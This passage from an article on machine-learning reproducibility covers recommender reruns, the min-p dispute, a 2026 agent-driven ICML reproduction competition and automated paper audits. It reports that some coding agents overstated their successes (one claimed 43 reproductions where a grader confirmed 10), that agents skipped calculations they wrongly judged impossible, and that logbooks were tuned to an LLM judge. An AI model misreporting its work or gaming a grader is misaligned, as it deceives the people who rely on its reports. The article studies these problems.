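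Ebesu and colleagues included a nearest-neighbour method but, according to the 2019 study, gave it no shrink term. They say they tuned every method, but the search settings they list include none for this one. Ferrari Dacrema's team tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. They varied the number of neighbours, k, from 5 to 800, the shrink term, h, from 0 to 1,000, and the way the data were weighted. The first five combinations were random, and a search program chose the other 30 based on earlier results.

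| Method | Hits in 2018 paper | Hits in 2019 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Item-based nearest neighbour | 69.9% | 81.2% (tuned) |
| User-based nearest neighbour | not tested | 82.1% (tuned) |
| NeuMF, the best rival in 2018 | 76.3% | not tested |
| CMN | 79.3% | 80.7% |

CMN's score moved by only 1.4 points, but its 9.4-point lead over the item-based method disappeared. The tuned item-based method led by 0.5 points, or about 26 users, on lists of five, and CMN was slightly ahead on lists of ten, so the two are best regarded as tied. The user-based version, which looks for similar people instead of similar articles, beat CMN at both list lengths.

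A rerun of the 2018 comparison as printed would again give the nearest-neighbour method no shrink term, and CMN should win again. Under the grading in the 50 percent study, that result would count as consistent. CMN did beat these rivals as they were set up, but people read such a table as evidence that the new method is better than what they already had, and CMN was not better on this data set.

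Ferrari Dacrema's team say they could reproduce the experiments on all three data sets, but on reviews from the website Epinions, their rerun of CMN had a hit rate of 42.0 percent, far below the published 60.2. Recommending the most popular items scored 54.3 percent, which beats the rerun but not the original. The team don't mention the gap between the rerun and the original in their discussion of CMN, so this is weaker evidence against the method than the CiteULike result.

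### Other errors that survive a rerun

A network's accuracy goes up and down as it makes repeated passes through the training data. Researchers should use separate validation data to decide when to stop. If they instead pick the pass with the best test score, they overstate their method's accuracy. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found this or a close variant in seven of the 12 papers they reran for the larger study. Rerunning the original code repeats the same choice, so it reproduces the inflated score.

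Results can also depend on how the released data were split. The paper that introduced SpectralCF came with the training and test files for one of its data sets, a collection of film ratings. With these files, SpectralCF found 50 percent more of the relevant films in its top 20 than the best simple method. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then split the same ratings at random, as the paper describes. On this split, SpectralCF found 18.4 percent of the relevant films, compared with 28.2 percent for the item-based nearest-neighbour method and 18.5 percent for recommending the most popular films. The released test file contained far more ratings of popular films than a random split would. The team asked SpectralCF's developers about this but got no explanation.

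### Whether the pattern has lasted

The larger study covered 26 papers from six conference series, 12 of which had a working setup. Simpler methods could outperform 11 of those 12 new methods, and nearest-neighbour or similarly basic methods were enough to beat eight of them. The exception was again Mult-VAE, which was clearly better on only one data set. Including tuning, the team fitted about 41,000 models, which took 253 days of computing time.

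The team tuned the older methods afresh but mostly kept the published settings for the new ones. This was reasonable, since the original authors had chosen those settings for the same data, although a fresh search might have helped some new methods. The team also had 13 simpler methods to choose from, so one could occasionally come out ahead by luck. Luck could explain a narrow defeat, but not a new method's loss to several simpler ones on most measures.

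Nobody answered the team's questions about ten of the 14 papers without a working setup. The team obtained unpublished code for two other papers by asking for it. The developers of a method called NeuRec tried to help, but the team still couldn't get the published numbers or find out why not.

The problem was still there in 2025. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, tested five newer models that try to infer what a user currently wants. Each performed worse than at least one traditional method, and for two of them the original code did not reproduce the published results. Nobody has an up-to-date rate for the whole field. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed the papers that the field's main conference accepted for its reproducibility track from 2020 to 2025. They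 found that these papers rely on the same few data sets as the research they examine, so they may miss problems that appear with other data.

### A disputed paper on text generation

A dispute about language models also centres on careful tuning. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assign a probability to every possible next token. A program called a sampler limits which tokens can be chosen. A common sampler, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90 percent. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, which keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as likely as the top one. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 50 percent, the cutoff is 5 percent.

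The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and earned a place as a talk. Nguyen and colleagues claimed "superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures". Temperature is a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, for more varied but less reliable text. They reported these scores (percentages of correct answers) for one model on school mathematics problems:

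| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 |

At a temperature of 1.5, min-p does far better than top-p. But both samplers do best at 0.7, where top-p leads by less than the margin of error. Reproducing this table exactly would support both readings.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, let each sampler try the same number of settings and compared the best scores. According to Schaeffer's blog post of the same name, the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three. Schaeffer's team also reanalysed the original human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues had left out the scores for one of the three samplers, a third of the data. Min-p was significantly ahead in five of the 12 comparisons that Schaeffer's team tested,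 but in only one after correction for the number of tests.

Nguyen and colleagues replied that the critics had used a prompt format meant for only one family of models. The critics had copied that format from Nguyen and colleagues' own notebook. When the critics reran the tests with the standard format, they got nearly the same results, except that min-p now came out ahead for two models. Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings, ran a new study with human readers, and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p. They still call min-p superior and defend comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly choose a temperature first.

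That defence is fair for people who need a high temperature, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit there, though every sampler performs worse in that range. It doesn't justify the claim that min-p is superior at all temperatures. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, also found small differences between samplers, with accuracy gaps of at most 2.4 points in the eight pairs they measured. They tested only a temperature of 1.0, so their results don't cover the high temperatures where the case for min-p is strongest.

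### A proposed track for refutations

Schaeffer and a larger group use the min-p critique as their example in a position paper, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025). They want conferences to review such critiques, publish them and link them to the original papers. They chose "Refutations and Critiques" over "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and technically correct even though the story told about it is misleading.

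The group proposes strict review with a right of reply to answer the objection that a special track would attract petty or hostile submissions. Critics can also be wrong, as when one team reported that a defence against manipulated images was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

In *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, would become an official track at its December 2026 conference. The track is open to failed reproductions and tests of whether a finding holds in new settings, but a journal must accept each paper first.

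### Errors in both directions

In the larger recommender study, requiring reruns to match the published scores would have rejected some conclusions that held. The developers who wrote the code for two of the older methods, CDL and CVAE, had noted a mistake in the original evaluation. The mistake inflated the published scores but did not change the order of the methods, so a correct rerun gives lower scores and still shows CVAE beating CDL. The 14 papers without a working setup would also lower the reproduction rate, although nobody had tested their methods.

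The opposite error was larger among the 12 papers the team could run, where far more results reproduced than beat simpler methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues name three papers whose published numbers they couldn't match exactly. If the other nine count as reproduced, which is generous given CMN's score on Epinions, the reproduction rate is 75 percent. Only one of the 12 (8 percent) clearly beat simpler methods, and only on one data set.

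These figures come from one field where simple methods are unusually strong, so they can't be used to correct the 50 percent figure. But Gundersen's team didn't add stronger competing methods when reproducing papers. XGBoost, the method from one of the 11 papers they reproduced, has since done well in demanding comparisons, but their study can't show how many of the other ten papers describe a method that would do the same.

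## The 2026 public effort to reproduce 2,226 conference papers with coding agents

Volunteers with coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and AlphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, ran the effort as a competition open to anyone who wanted to reproduce a paper from that year's ICML conference. By comparison, Raff spent about five years on 255 papers, and Gundersen's team recorded 708 hours on 22.

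Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face described the results in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026). According to a summary of that report on the website Plushcap, 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks, or about three per paper. The logbooks are public records of what the participants' agents did and found. The conference accepted 6,636 papers, according to Alpha-Search's *ICML 2026 Spotlight* (2026), so participants examined about a third of them.

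### From a paper to a verdict

The organisers' software extracted a short list of claims from each paper, often five or six. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents, describes the next steps. An agent read the paper and any released code, then gave each claim its own page in a logbook, with the setup, the commands it ran and the results. It had to attempt the reproduction even if there was no code or data. It also had to publish its scripts and output files, along with a table comparing its attempt with a full reproduction in scope and cost.

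For each empirical claim, the agent was supposed to run at least one substantial experiment. If that wasn't feasible, it could run a smaller or substitute experiment, but it had to explain why and label the result "toy". Under the competition rules published by Hugging Face (2026), a participant could replace a paid language model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction rather than a toy one, as long as the model itself wasn't the paper's contribution.

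An automated judge, itself a language model, then read the logbook and marked each claim as verified, falsified, toy or inconclusive.

Abid's report gives a total of 35,908 extracted claims, which probably counts a claim again for every logbook that tested it. The total averages 5.3 claims per logbook, which fits the individual logbooks. If every claim were different, the average would be 16 per paper, which is far too many.

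### What the points rewarded

A logbook earned two points for each claim the judge marked as verified or falsified, one for a toy result and none for an inconclusive one. Participants therefore had no reason to prefer agreeing with a paper to contradicting it, but they did have a reason to choose claims they could settle quickly. A paper with six claims was worth up to 12 points whether the work took an hour or two weeks. Each participant could score only one logbook per paper, so they had to cover many papers to climb the leaderboard.

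According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 applicants received $20 each for computing. A company called SAI audited the conference's oral papers in July 2026 and put the median cost of fully reproducing one at about $8,900, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026).

The leaderboard suggests how the most successful participants responded. When the runner-up, ProCreations, posted about the result on Hugging Face, a commenter replied with a breakdown of the top two scores from the public records:

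| Account | Logbooks | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 | 3,863 |
| ProCreations | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 | 3,805 |

Each account averaged about 19 logbooks a day, and the judge marked 98 percent of their claims verified or falsified. That pace leaves little time for training large models. Logbooks by Tang, a participant, include numerical checks of theoretical papers, run on an ordinary processor, and cover five benchmark papers that required only running existing models. Papers that need weeks of training probably either attracted fewer participants or received verdicts of "toy" or "inconclusive."

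The two accounts also produced a large share of the results. The judge left only 171 of ai-sherpa's claims unverified, so at least 192 of its 363 logbooks had every claim verified. The competition yielded 266 fully reproduced papers. If one such logbook was enough for a paper to count, most of the 266 could have come from ai-sherpa alone.

Hugging Face offered two $500 awards for a single outstanding logbook, and its *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) says the organisers will review the winners' logbooks themselves. That review won't cover the thousands of other verdicts behind the published rates.

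### Results under four rules

The percentages for full reproductions and conflicts, and the approximate numbers of papers, are calculated here from the figures in the summary of Abid's report.

| What counts | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Paper fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 512 | 23% |
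| Different teams got conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

The groups overlap, since a paper can have one verified claim and another that an agent falsified. Even if the 51 and 23 percent had no papers in common, 26 percent of papers would have neither kind of result. If the 242 papers with conflicting results belong to both groups, that share rises to at least 37 percent. According to the summary, many of the inconclusive cases were due to missing materials or tests on too small a scale, so they are not evidence that the papers were wrong.

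The share of papers with a verified claim would rise to at least 69 percent if it covered only papers with at least one verified, falsified or contested claim. Counting all 6,636 accepted papers would lower the share to 17 percent, but nobody in the competition had looked at two thirds of them.

The commenter's recount produced numbers close to two of Abid's totals. It found 6,836 logbooks linked to a paper, and 240 papers for which the judge had marked the same claim as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The recount doesn't include the 51 percent or the 266.

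### Why 51 percent is so close to the older 50 percent

Gundersen's team also counted a paper as reproduced if a single result held up, so the two headline rates use a similarly lenient rule. But a paper in the competition had many more chances to pass, because the 35,908 claim verdicts average about 16 per paper, while Gundersen's team often completed only one or two experiments per paper. If each of 16 verdicts had an independent 5 percent chance of being verified, 56 percent of papers would have at least one verified claim. Verdicts on the same paper aren't independent, and neither were the experiments in the older study, so the real effect is weaker.

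Other differences have the opposite effect. Gundersen's team excluded papers with closed data before calculating its rate, whereas the competition's denominator included every paper with a published logbook, even if the agent had no data to work with. A careless logbook could therefore lower the rate by adding a paper that nobody had seriously tested.

The competition also included theorems, whereas the older study contained only empirical papers. An agent can check a theorem numerically, but if the paper had no experiment to repeat, this is not reproduction in the sense used here. One sound counterexample refutes a theorem, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is true, because a numerical check covers only some of the infinitely many cases to which the theorem applies.

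The two rates measure such different things that it is a coincidence both came out near one half, and they are no longer similar under stricter rules. Participants fully reproduced 12 percent of the ICML papers. In the older study, every completed experiment held up in 27 percent of papers, but only 5 percent of papers had all their experiments both completed and held up.

The larger sample narrows the 95 percent interval to between 49 and 53 percent, but it doesn't make 51 percent a better estimate for the field, because participants chose the papers themselves.

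### Logbooks that recalculate and logbooks that substitute

Some participants found problems without running any model. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations examined a paper that introduces REL, a test of how well language models reason about relations between several things. All six extracted claims concerned numbers or definitions, so the agent recalculated them from the paper's tables and figures. This took a few seconds of computing, and ProCreations marked all six as falsified.

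One claim was that accuracy drops by 39.7 percent between two tasks. The logbook records a drop of 39.7 percentage points, which is 60 percent of the starting level, so accuracy must have fallen from about 66 percent to about 26 percent. For another claim, the logbook records a drop of 91 percent, while the paper reports 93 percent.

These corrections are useful, and anyone can check the arithmetic. They differ a lot in importance, but all count equally toward the total of six falsified claims. The first error makes the paper's finding look weaker than it is, since the models did even worse on the harder task than the text suggests. The gap between 91 and 93 percent makes no substantive difference, and Raff would have accepted it under his 10 percent rule. A more serious objection is to a comparison the paper makes for small problems. According to the logbook, the published figures are averages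 over problems of all sizes, and the order reverses for the small ones.

Recalculation also tests only whether a study's text agrees with its tables. The tables could be wrong too, and the agent never tested a language model on REL's questions.

ProCreations went somewhat further in *Reproduction logbook*, which uses the data and trained models released for a paper on training language models to reason. It lists five claims as verified and one as falsified. The falsified claim is that rewarding a model for its reasoning process as well as its final answer both reduces shortcuts and improves reasoning. The released results for one set of hard problems support the first part of this claim, since the shortcut rate fell from 46 percent to 38 or 25 percent, depending on the reward. But they contradict the second part, since the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts also fell,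 from 42.8 percent to 3.1 or 0.7 percent.

At the other extreme, Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to reproduce a paper about processing long texts in segments to save memory. One of the paper's claims is that the method's peak memory use is about one-sixth that of a standard approach. Ighomena had a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer ten mathematics problems twice each, and it solved three. In the logbook, this result is described as "directionally consistent" with the memory claim and labeled "toy".

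The test involved no long text, didn't measure memory, and didn't use the paper's method, so its outcome would have been the same if the claim were false. Ighomena ran similar five-problem tests for a paper on recommending AI agents to users and for another on a training method. The small scale is disclosed in all three logbooks, and four of the six claims in the one on memory are marked inconclusive. But a toy experiment should be a reduced version of the original or a reasonable stand-in for it, and ten unrelated problems are neither.

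The verdicts in these logbooks appear to be the participants' own, so they don't show whether the judge agreed. Even if the judge accepted Ighomena's labels, a toy result would earn a point without counting as a verified claim.

### One corollary, two verdicts

The commenter who recounted the scores found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The ProCreations account had 267 falsified claims, and the judge had marked 142 of them as verified in other logbooks, with exactly the same wording.

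One of these is a corollary in a paper on balancing learning rates, which control how fast each layer of a network changes during training. The corollary applies to values of a quantity α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 with networks of 60 widths, found that the balanced setting was a local maximum, and reported the corollary as false. Another participant, AceVikings, tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 with three widths. A run at 0.66 didn't fit the corollary, but AceVikings attributed this to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks.

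The commenter argues that the judge made no mistake, because its instructions were to grade each logbook on the evidence it contained, and so the verdict "describes the logbook, not the paper". That fairly explains how the two verdicts came about, but they can't both be right about the corollary. If the calculation at 2/3 is correct, the corollary is false as stated, no matter how many smaller values it holds for. Excluding the endpoint might be enough to fix it.

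The headline rate of 51 percent is the share of papers for which at least one participant produced a logbook that convinced the judge about at least one claim. It does not measure whether those claims are true.

Participants could also revise a logbook and have it judged again. *Claude Code traces preview* (Misra, 2026) contains the instructions given to a coding agent working on a prize-winning ICML paper about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The logbook had three points out of ten on 30 July and five a day later. The paper had not changed, but the verdict on one claim had gone from "inconclusive" to "falsified", another from "toy" to "verified", and a third from "toy" to "inconclusive".

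Revision can improve the science. The judge had sensibly objected that one experiment tested only a component of the method, as a human reviewer might also have done, and the agent was instructed to run the complete method instead. However, the instructions also listed features that had earned high marks in 16 earlier logbooks, such as stating the exact number of cases checked, and set a target of five more points. Some of those features are good practice, but a participant who tunes a logbook to a known judge may earn a higher score without producing better evidence.

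### How often the judge was right

The organisers' rules and guides give no error rate for the judge, and neither does the summary of Abid's report. The commenter found that one language model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook, so any systematic weakness in its judging would have affected all the results.

If the verdicts are statements about the papers, at least one verdict is wrong on each of the 405 claims with conflicting verdicts. That makes at least 405 errors, about 1 percent of the 35,908. The true error rate could be much higher, because this count misses mistakes on claims that only one person tested and mistakes that several agents shared.

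Misra's logbook appears to contain an error of this kind. One extracted claim was that the number of steps the method needs is bounded by the dimension of the data, apart from logarithmic factors. According to the instructions, this misquotes the paper, whose result depends on the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary. The agent was told to show that the number of steps stays flat as the full dimension grows, and to report this as falsifying the claim as worded. The next day's instructions list the claim as falsified.

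But the claim sets an upper limit that grows, so a step count that doesn't grow is compatible even with the extracted wording. The same reasoning appears in the instructions for the intrinsic dimension, where growth slower than the limit allows counts as support for the paper. Unless the verdict changed before the deadline, a mistake by the participant and the judge would therefore put the paper among the 23 percent with a falsified or contested claim.

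Human reviewers confirmed some of the claimed falsifications and disproved others. According to the summary of Abid's report, the confirmed problems include a flawed theorem about robustness and a mismatch between the loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise) in one paper's theory and the one in its code. In another case, filler tokens that make texts equally long had distorted an evaluation. Short experiments had missed some counterexamples that appeared only in long runs. Several authors confirmed findings and began to correct their papers. The summary doesn't give the number of confirmed or disproved falsifications, so the 23 percent is the share of papers with a disputed claim, and the share with a confirmed error is unknown.

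## Automated audits of selected and random conference papers

In the Hugging Face challenge, participants chose which papers to test. Other groups chose a set of papers in advance and ran agents on all of them. One company took every paper that ICML 2026 selected for a talk, and several research teams drew papers at random from a conference. Choosing the set in advance removes the bias in participants' choices, but when an agent fails to reproduce a result, the fault may still lie with the agent.

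### Every oral paper at ICML 2026

In July 2026, SAI audited all 168 of the conference's oral papers, the top 0.7 percent of 23,918 submissions. Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, co-founded the company. Its system, SAI Review, reads a paper, downloads the code, data and trained models, runs experiments and compares the results with the published ones. According to 虎嗅网, 104 of the papers had public code and SAI completed 105 reproductions, but the site doesn't explain the difference. The system reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80 percent in eight.

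虎嗅网 counts the 34 and the eight among the 105. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts them among 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The right denominator is probably 92, because SAI also calculated its median separately for papers with at least one, three or five claims, and a five-claim minimum would fit that method.

| Denominator | Over 40% of claims reproduced | Over 80% reproduced |
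|---|---|---|
| 92 papers with at least five checkable claims | 37% | 9% |
| 105 completed reproductions | 32% | 8% |
| 168 oral papers | 20% | 5% |

The last row treats every paper that SAI couldn't test as a failure, including those without code.

In the median paper, SAI reproduced 28 to 30 percent of the claims, depending on the minimum number of claims. When it left out experiments that it never ran, stopped early or couldn't fit on its hardware, the median rose to between 42 and 50 percent.

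The scoring rule explains much of why these figures are lower than the 50 percent from Gundersen's team. If the median paper had 28 percent of its claims reproduced, at least half of the papers had at least one claim reproduced. SAI's rate would then be 50 percent or higher under a rule that requires only one match. Under Raff's rule that 75 percent of claims must hold, it would be between 9 and 37 percent of the 92 papers.

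Some of the problems SAI reported clearly lie with the papers or their materials. One paper's main selling point was training only 0.77 percent of a base model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31 percent trained, about eight times as much. Another printed a reliability table based on scores from a judge model, but its code included neither that model nor a script to calculate the table. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

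SAI estimates that a full rerun would cost a median of $8,900 per paper at Google Cloud's list prices. The press accounts don't include what the company actually spent. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive almost $2.2 million, so those 17 alone would cost at least about $3.8 million. SAI must have left some experiments out, as the higher median also implies, so a "completed" reproduction here can't mean that every experiment in the paper was run.

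程 describes SAI as a research-review company, and low rates are good publicity for a firm that checks papers. (Tan's university group has also built an open-source reviewing tool, OpenAIReview, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute.) This commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but neither press account mentions an error rate for SAI Review or an outside check of its verdicts, so it is hard to know how many of the missing claims are the system's own failures.

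### A random sample, checked mainly by reading code

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 empirical papers at random from the NeurIPS 2025 main track for *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their results therefore describe ordinary empirical papers as well as the most celebrated ones.

The AuditOwl system uses an agent to compare a paper's claims with its code. In a separate pass, the system tries to refute each problem the agent reported. The agent checked about half of the findings by writing a short program for each, but AuditOwl mainly inspects code and doesn't rerun whole studies.

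The team could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers. This roughly agrees with the estimate by Salunkhe and colleagues, who classified 687 papers from the same conference for RECLAIM, their test of agents, and found code for at least 77 percent, or about 81 percent excluding non-empirical papers.

AuditOwl located code that produces every traced result for only eight of the 100 papers (95 percent Wilson interval, 4 to 15 percent). It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code.

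The 8 percent is not a reproduction rate. Complete code can still produce different numbers when somebody runs it, and a result can be correct even if the authors forgot to upload one script. The rule is also very strict, because a single untraceable result fails a paper.

Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings, taken from 30 papers. They judged two incorrect (1.7 percent) and another ten trivial, for a combined 10.0 percent. This low rate of false alarms doesn't measure how many problems AuditOwl missed, and systems of this kind can miss a lot. Another checker, based on GPT-5, looks for objective errors in papers. About 83 percent of the errors it reported were real, but it missed roughly 40 percent of all real errors.

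### Plans that never run and plans that miss the number

*PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts audit failures that occur before any code runs separately from those that occur afterwards. Its system, meant to give authors feedback before they submit, turns a paper's experimental claims into plans, each with a command to run and a published number to match. Lin, Hu and colleagues tested it on 40 papers with code and data. Ten were ICML papers selected as orals or spotlights, ten were AI-written papers from the Agents4Science venue, and 20 came from journals in the natural and social sciences.

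| | Plans | Ran | Matched | Matched, of plans that ran | Matched, of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML papers | 167 | 132 | 19 | 14% | 11% |
| AI-written papers | 86 | 18 | 13 | 72% | 15% |

The AI-written papers did five times as well as the ICML papers among plans that ran, but the two groups were almost level across all plans. Most of the ICML plans ran but then missed the published number or broke down, while most plans for the AI-written papers never ran a command.

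Neither kind of failure shows that a result is false. The 113 ICML plans that ran without a match include partial matches and crashes as well as wrong numbers. A language model decided in context what counted as a match, with no fixed threshold. Among the AI-written papers, restricted data stopped some plans, and others were near-duplicates that failed for the same reason as the plan they repeated. The system created these duplicates, which inflate the denominator. The 18 plans that ran may also have been unusually easy.

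Among the plans that ran, across all 40 papers, 11 percent of those that involved training a model gave a match, compared with 39 percent of those that used an already trained model and 49 percent of those that repeated a statistical analysis. A group of papers that requires more training would have a lower match rate for that reason alone. Lin and colleagues say they don't treat pass rates as a ranking of quality.

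SAI's two medians reflect the same distinction. The lower one, 28 to 30 percent, counts claims whose experiments never ran as not reproduced, so it measures how much of a paper SAI's system could confirm in practice. The higher one, 42 to 50 percent, is closer to a test of the published results, although a run can still fail to match them because the agent set it up badly.

### How agents do with different materials

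Salunkhe and colleagues sorted their 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers into three groups to see how much reproduction depends on what authors release. For each paper, they chose in advance one result for an agent to reproduce, using the version that needed the least compute but still supported the paper's central claim. For one paper, the agent had to come within a stated tolerance of 79.42 percent accuracy on a set of satellite images.

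| Materials available | Best agent's successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 14/34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 9/33 | 27% |
| Data only | 5/33 | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced the most results in each of the first two groups, with 14 and nine, but only four in the third, where another agent reproduced five. Chance could easily produce the drop from 14 to nine, but not the drop from 14 to four. The other three agents did about equally well with and without a trained model. Results therefore differed most clearly by whether the authors had released code, as in the 50 percent study.

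Salunkhe and colleagues deliberately chose groups of nearly equal size. If the groups were weighted by how common each kind of paper was in their classification of the conference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate would be about 30 percent instead of 27. This assumes that papers too expensive for the test would have done as well as the ones included, which is doubtful because the agents scored lower on more expensive papers.

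The first row is more surprising. Every agent failed on most of the papers, even though a person had confirmed that the code, data and trained model were all available. Failed runs are evidently common even when an outsider has everything the authors could be expected to provide.

The runs cost $12.21 each on average, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. Both figures are far below SAI's $8,900 because Salunkhe and colleagues asked for one inexpensive result from each paper, while SAI's figure covers a complete rerun.

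### How well automated grading agrees with people

Salunkhe and colleagues used a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, to grade the agents' attempts. It traced each reported number back to the run that produced it and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. It confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts, while the agents had claimed 128. Some agents overcounted their successes and others undercounted them. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the grader confirmed 27.

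Three people then graded the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the model's scores. Agreement on which runs counted as reproduced had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines two shares: how many of the grader's successes the people accepted, and how many of the people's successes the grader found. The formula is

F1 = 2a / (g + h),

where g and h are the numbers of successes according to the grader and the people, and a is the number they have in common. If the people had also counted 73 successes, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that about 60 were the same runs and 13 on each side were different. The overall rate would be identical, but roughly one in six of the successes would belong to the wrong papers. Grading of this quality is good enough to estimate a rate for a group of papers. For a verdict on a single paper it is shakier.

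Only one person graded each run, so the comparison also can't measure how often two people would have disagreed. The graders used the records of each run to judge whether the agent had reproduced the result, and did not repeat the experiment themselves.

### Whether the paper or the agent failed

In 76 of the 400 attempts, an agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues say they can't separate the agents' errors from variation due to seeds and hardware, because nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers. They add that they would need an exhaustive human reproduction to tell agent errors from errors in the papers.

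It takes less work to include results that someone has already reproduced. If an agent fails to reproduce one of those, the problem probably isn't in the paper. Kohler and colleagues did this when they gave their agents 48 social-science papers that people had found reproducible. *ReproBridge* (2026) does the same for machine learning. It started with 742 ICML 2026 spotlight papers, found 241 that had code and weren't purely theoretical, and drew 50 of these at random. It then dropped 14 because of missing materials, heavy computing needs or closed models. Reference runs for the remaining 36 papers gave compatible numbers for 1,029 of 1,463 results (70 percent), and those 1,029 became the test set.

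Results known to be reproducible can also serve as controls for roughly correcting an agent's reproduction rate. Suppose an agent reproduces 80 percent of the controls and 40 percent of a new set of results. If the new results are as hard to run as the controls and the agent never reports a false success, about half of the new results (0.4/0.8) are reproducible. But the controls are probably easier than average, because somebody has already managed to run them, so this correction is probably too small.

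The 70 percent rate in *ReproBridge* comes from the same conference as SAI's median of 28 to 30 percent. The *ReproBridge* team left out papers with the worst practical obstacles and counted only main-table results for each paper's own method. They also pooled the results, so papers with large tables count for more. The two rates can't be compared directly, but the gap is a reason not to treat SAI's median as the share of sound claims in leading ICML papers.

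Repeated runs make an agent less likely to miss a sound result. An agent with a 40 percent chance of reproducing such a result in one attempt has a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.6³). Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent once per paper, so some of the failures they recorded would probably become successes on a second try. Extra runs also raise the chance of a false success, so each one needs equally strict grading.

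Comparing agents can show where a failure comes from. MiniMax-M2.7 failed to install the software for several papers because some packages had no prebuilt version for the cluster's processors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met the same kind of gap and, on one paper, built the missing package from source, so a failed installation alone doesn't show that a paper's dependencies are broken. The stronger agents, however, ran the wrong released model or file as often as the weaker ones. For seven papers, the released settings differed from those in the text, a fault in the materials that could mislead anyone. Agreement between agents is still imperfect evidence against a paper, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

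If a small change to the agent removes a failure, the failure came from the agent rather than the paper. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) describes agents that repeated calculations from computational physics papers and came within 5 percent of the published value for 76 percent of 571 claims. In early runs, the agents often skipped a calculation because they wrongly concluded that the simulation software couldn't do it. The researchers gave them two short text files of advice and a rule to consult the files before declaring anything impossible. The agents then stopped making this mistake on 15 test papers. An audit that used the original agents would have counted the skipped calculations as not reproduced.

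Human reviewers can catch errors before they reach a published count, but it matters whether they have a stake in the paper. The researchers who checked AuditOwl had none. Lin and colleagues asked authors to judge 1,299 automated comments on their own drafts, and the authors accepted 71 percent as real issues. They accepted 67 percent of the comments labeled as errors, the higher-confidence label, and 71 percent of those labeled as warnings. Authors may resist criticism of their work, but they also know things an outsider can't find in the paper. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) uses both authors and outside reviewers. Authors first declare which results their code should reproduce and how. An agent tests this and drafts requests for clarification or repair, and a human reviewer decides which to send. The agent checks the code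 again after the authors respond, so a missing file that they can supply in a day no longer counts against the result.

### A study in which every target matched

At the other extreme, Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent try to replicate four papers three times each, and it matched all 158 recorded targets. The papers use machine learning for problems in physics and engineering, such as recovering a system's equations from measurements. Hans and Bilionis chose them because they called for different kinds of evidence.

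The perfect score is due in large part to the procedure. The agent drew up its own list of targets for each paper, and different runs could divide the same result into different numbers of targets, so another run could have produced a total other than 158. A follow-up prompt then told the agent to reopen its work and continue until it had matched every target. Success wasn't guaranteed, since a run that never matched them all would have counted as incomplete, but the agent was pushed much harder to finish than one that is free to stop at any point.

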